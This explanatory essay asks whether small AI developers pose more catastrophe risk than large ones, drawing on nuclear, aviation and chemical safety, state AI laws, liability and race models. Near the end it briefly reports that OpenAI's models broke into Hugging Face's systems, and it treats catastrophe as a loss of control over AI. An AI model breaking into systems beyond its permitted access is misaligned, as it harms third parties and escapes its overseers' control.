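The New York terms are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster, a law firm, says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois audits are the first any state has required.

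SB 53 measures a developer's size by training compute and revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and publish some information about each new model. Only those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework.

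SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds can classify the same developer differently. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant counts as large because of its parent's revenue, while an independent company with revenue of $400 million does not, even if its model is just as powerful. The independent company could avoid the stricter duties while posing nearly the same hazard, as a chemical site can by keeping its stock just below the EPA's threshold. US aviation rules depend on the size of the aircraft rather than the airline's income, which is closer to SB 53's computing threshold than to its revenue threshold.

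A revenue threshold is practical because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team. It exempts start-ups whose models pose little danger from the framework requirement, but it also exempts small companies with very capable models, which may have the least money to pay for any harm.

The federal government has based its interventions mainly on how capable a model is. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

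The state laws will produce more consistent reports of serious incidents, but not a full record. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly as events that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so the false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not count. New York will collect reports only from developers above its revenue threshold, and California does not require them from companies whose models stay below its computing threshold.

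## Whether the pattern applies to AI developers

Many researchers have compared AI with nuclear power or aviation, but few have asked whether small AI developers are likely to be more dangerous than large ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most are about how governments should control the technology. A newer group uses the US nuclear and aviation regulators as models for domestic safety rules. One proposal borrows the nuclear principle that operators must show their risks are below set limits.

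Other authors make similar comparisons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses nuclear power as a model for handling rare disasters and aviation software as a model for independent checks. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that any organisation using AI for high-risk work must function like the high-reliability organisations that the Berkeley group studied. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for new models.

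Critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI has uses throughout the economy and that anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. Hatz replies that comparisons can be useful despite such differences, because they can teach us why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

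Her defence works better for policy ideas than for accident rates. A government can adapt a nuclear rule to AI, but a finding that small operators have more accidents carries over only if its cause is also present among AI developers. No study has tested whether it is, so any conclusion about small developers is an inference from findings in other industries.

### Rules and money

Lighter rules would make small developers more dangerous if the rules they are spared require precautions that prevent accidents. US aviation rules required such precautions. Larger airliners, for example, had to be able to cope safely with an engine failure on take-off. The state AI laws mostly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Exempt developers therefore avoid disclosure more than engineering work, which is a reason to expect lighter rules to affect safety less than they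 did in aviation.

Large companies have also accepted some voluntary controls. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between identical developers and finds that they would use part of any safety gain to go faster. In the main scenario, raising every developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise the share they spend on improving their models from 50% to 75%. The 75% starting risk is an illustrative assumption, not an estimate.

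The evidence on limited liability applies to AI if small developers could not pay for the harm they might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could pay $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed to raise new money from investors. These judgments date from mid-2025, when investors valued Mistral at about $6 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, and are out of date for the fastest-growing companies.

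The harm from a worse disaster could exceed any developer's assets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would cut its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would save society an expected $10 billion a year. In Shavell's model, it would save a firm worth $300 billion only $300 million a year, and a firm worth $6 billion $6 million. The smaller firm has less reason to take the precaution, but even the larger one would bear only 3% of the harm.

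Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for the worst AI accidents, based on nuclear law. By 2025 Trout no longer thought limited liability was the main problem, and doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The race for customers and investors seemed more important, because a start-up that falls behind may fail long before anyone can sue it.

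Trout cites Rose's airline study as evidence that financial pressure can make firms less safe. Rose's result would apply to AI developers only if those short of money cut the work that prevents catastrophes. Trout thinks competition gives developers good reason to fix everyday errors, which put customers off, but little reason to spend money on preventing rare disasters. Large companies face financial pressure too. By one estimate, OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024.

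Safety research is also a fixed cost, which is harder for a small company to bear, but a small company can copy methods that larger ones publish. Trout worries that copying discourages everyone from doing the research, but it should also narrow the gap between the developers that do it and those that don't. A small developer benefits only if it has people who can apply the methods and is willing to delay a release when the methods reveal a problem.

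### Experience

All AI developers are young, so differences in experience are smaller than in aviation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that no frontier laboratory is much more than a decade old. Boeing, by contrast, had five decades of experience with the 737 when it developed the 737 MAX.

The airline findings would apply to AI developers if safety depended on what an organisation had learned and not just on what its staff already knew. Many AI staff work in California, which does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so they can change employers easily. A start-up can therefore hire people who have already built and tested leading models. Experienced staff may still not be enough. T2's owners had worked in the chemical industry but not with reactive processes. A new AI company could make a similar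 mistake if its staff knew how to train models but had never tested one for dangerous abilities.

Founders' attitudes could make start-ups riskier too. Trout notes that technology founders tend to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk. The company that builds the most powerful system first may also underestimate the danger most. If so, the most reckless developer could be a large one, because its willingness to take risks helped it grow.

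Experience can also make companies complacent. Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea of normalisation of deviance to the leading developers, arguing that each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They accept that they have no proof. Companies may have rewritten their safety policies because they learned something or because their standards slipped. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether the changes followed new safety findings or competitors' moves, but leave that test to future research.

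### The quantity of hazard

The chemical data give the best reason to doubt that small developers are more dangerous. Small sites had fewer accidents than large ones, and they also stored less hazardous material. The same would be true of AI if small developers had less capable models and those models were less able to cause a catastrophe.

Small developers' models are usually less capable, but the gap may not last long, because open models are only months behind the most advanced ones. A chemical depot, by contrast, can stay small for decades. If models become able to cause a catastrophe at some fixed level of capability, small developers will reach that level later than large ones, and many of them may reach it at about the same time. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal thinks disaster is much more likely if more than a few well-resourced groups can build AI with general human-level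 abilities. The delay before small developers reach the dangerous level is still useful if the first developers to reach it discover the dangers and others use the time to prepare.

How widely an AI system is used matters as well as how capable it is. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. A large developer's popular chatbot could therefore cause more of this harm than a small developer's less carefully built one.

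Accidents with weak models may also reveal little about the worst dangers. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any clear disaster people survive will probably come from a system much weaker than one that could kill everyone. By the same reasoning, a small developer's good record with weak models would be poor evidence that it could handle a powerful model safely.

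### Many copies and large organisations

A nuclear company with several reactors can apply what it learns at one to the others, although the evidence that large fleets are safer is weak. An AI developer may run a huge number of copies of a single model. The copies all have the same faults, so they are more like a single reactor design used everywhere than a fleet of separate reactors. Heavy use helps the developer find faults sooner, and the developer can correct every copy on its own servers at once. This favours large developers only if minor incidents reveal a fault before it causes a catastrophe.

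Small nuclear operators can also learn from other companies through INPO, the industry's own inspection body. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, as a possible start towards something similar, but with a very long way to go. INPO has considerable power over its members. A plant owner must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

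If the complexity lies in the model, Perrow's theory of complex systems gives little reason to expect accident rates to differ by company size, because a small company's model can behave just as unexpectedly as a large company's. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines his theory with high-reliability research and argues that good practices can limit a gradual decline in safety, but that an unlikely event may still turn such a decline into an uncontrollable accident.

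Size is more likely to affect how a developer handles warnings. Barkett and colleagues argue that large developers separate safety staff from product teams and senior managers, so warnings may not reach the people who make decisions. In a company of 50 people, everyone may hear about a serious problem the same day. But Barkett and colleagues also want safety teams to report separately from the managers under pressure to release a model, and a company that small may have too few people for that.

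### Five large developers and 20 small ones

The total risk depends on how many developers there are, how careful each one is and how much damage a mistake could do. Let pᵢ be developer i's probability of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe among n developers is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The numbers in the table are invented. They assume five large developers and 20 small ones, and a "lapse" is a serious safety mistake.

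| Assumption about small developers | Yearly risk at each large developer | Yearly risk at each small developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As careful as large ones, with equally dangerous models | 1% | 1% | 22% |
| Three times as many lapses | 1% | 3% | 48% |
| Three times as many lapses, each one-thirtieth as likely to be catastrophic | 1% | 0.1% | 7% |

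In the first row, for example, P = 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. The five large developers alone would have a 5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

The same carelessness at small developers more than doubles the total risk in the second row, but raises it only from 5.5% to 6.8% in the third, where their models are less dangerous. The best policy therefore differs. In the second row, halving the risk at every large developer would reduce the total only from 48% to 47%, while closing all the small developers would reduce it to 5%. In the third, halving the risk at every large developer would reduce the total to about 4%, slightly better than closing all 20 small ones.

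With these numbers, the small developers together pose more risk than the large ones if each poses more than a quarter of a large developer's risk. If each small developer has three times as many lapses as a large one, they pass that threshold when each of their lapses is more than one-twelfth as likely to be catastrophic as a large developer's. As small developers' models catch up, the total could move from the third row towards the second even if nobody becomes less careful.

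A developer might argue that it adds little to the risk others already create. *Marginal risk is BS* replies that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so a simple calculation would make each responsible for between a tenth and a third of the total risk. The increase from one more developer is somewhat smaller, because another developer might have caused a catastrophe anyway. In the first row, for example, the 25th developer adds about 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.

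### Shared models and shared mistakes

AI developers' risks are unlikely to be independent, because many developers use similar data and methods, and even the same models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how weaknesses in a large model can pass to smaller models trained on its outputs. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A small developer that copies a safer company's model may therefore reproduce that model's hidden faults along with its good behaviour.

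Models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The size of the effect is uncertain, because *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change greatly with the choice of models, questions and definition of independence. Shared wrong answers are also only indirect evidence about the risk of shared catastrophes.

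If each developer's own risk stays the same, shared faults make at least one catastrophe in a given year less likely, but they make several at once more likely. In the first row of the table, the chance of at least one could be as low as 1% if the same fault caused every failure. It would be about 12% if half of each developer's risk came from a fault common to all 25. The expected number of developers that cause a catastrophe would be 0.25 a year in every case. But a shared fault may also raise each developer's risk, and then the expected number could rise.

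### Pressure to catch up

Developers also affect one another by competing. In Gan's model, a developer that goes faster improves its chance of winning the market but bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole race to get a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The probability is 53% with two developers, 75% with three (where H is 1.39) and 81% with four or five. These figures hold the industry's hazard at any given speed constant, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. Gan also tried a version in which each extra developer brings its own hazard. More competition can then make each developer slow down, but the total risk still rises as the number of developers goes from one to five. Because all the developers are identical, the model cannot show whether a small newcomer adds as much risk as a large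 one.

An older model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), allows some developers to ignore safety. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will ignore safety and win the race. For illustration, if each developer independently had a 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance of at least one doing so would be 41% with five developers and 93% with 25. A small developer would win this way only if the time it saved on safety made up for having less computing power.

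A careless small developer could also make large ones less safe without having an accident itself. GovAI warns that if one company weakens its safeguards, many others may respond by weakening theirs at the same time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. That would raise the 1% risk shown in the table for large developers, which matters most when they have the most dangerous models.

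### Where the comparison is weakest

The findings on experience come from industries with fairly stable technology. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so its mechanics' knowledge stays useful. AI developers replace their models within months. Moonshot's latest model was so much better at hacking than its predecessor that experience with the old one was a poor guide to what the new one could do. Experience therefore gives an older developer less of an advantage over a newcomer, unless the older developer also has the most advanced models to learn from.

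Airlines and nuclear operators also need a regulator's approval before they start, so the small operators in the accident studies had already passed some test of competence, and the worst applicants may never have appeared in the data. US developers do not have to pass a similar test before they release a model, so small AI companies could differ from large ones more than small airlines differed from large airlines. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards, while AI has no comparable scale. Some researchers want developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

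Approval does not guarantee safety, as two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 showed. Faulty sensor data caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf. They see the same weakness in AI companies that write, test and enforce their own safety policies. Independent reviewers would also be hard to find for an AI approval system, because most of the people able to judge the models work for the companies that build them.

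Harm from AI may spread further than harm from a crash or a chemical leak. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Nuclear law deals with harm across borders by making the reactor's operator pay without proof of fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that applying this approach to AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Responsibility may also be hard to assign, since MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists no known developer for the systems in almost half of reported incidents.

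If one accident could cause worldwide harm, researchers may never be able to compare developers by their accident records. Studies of airlines and chemical sites depend on many separate accidents that the industry survives and learns from. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI disaster might be both impossible to recover from and too unclear to learn from.

Open-weight models differ most from the industrial cases. ValuJet could stop flying and OpenAI could pause its training, but a developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have copied. Hatz reports that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. Old oil wells are a closer comparison because they can keep leaking after their owner goes bankrupt, although a well stays in one place. Counting developers also understates the number of operators, since everyone who runs a downloaded model is an operator.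 In the table's terms, a released model with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would add about a 1% chance over ten years, even if its developer closed after the first year.

Gan's model gives one reason to think openness could make AI development safer. If every developer published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. The model also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the danger that someone will download an AI model and use it to attack others.
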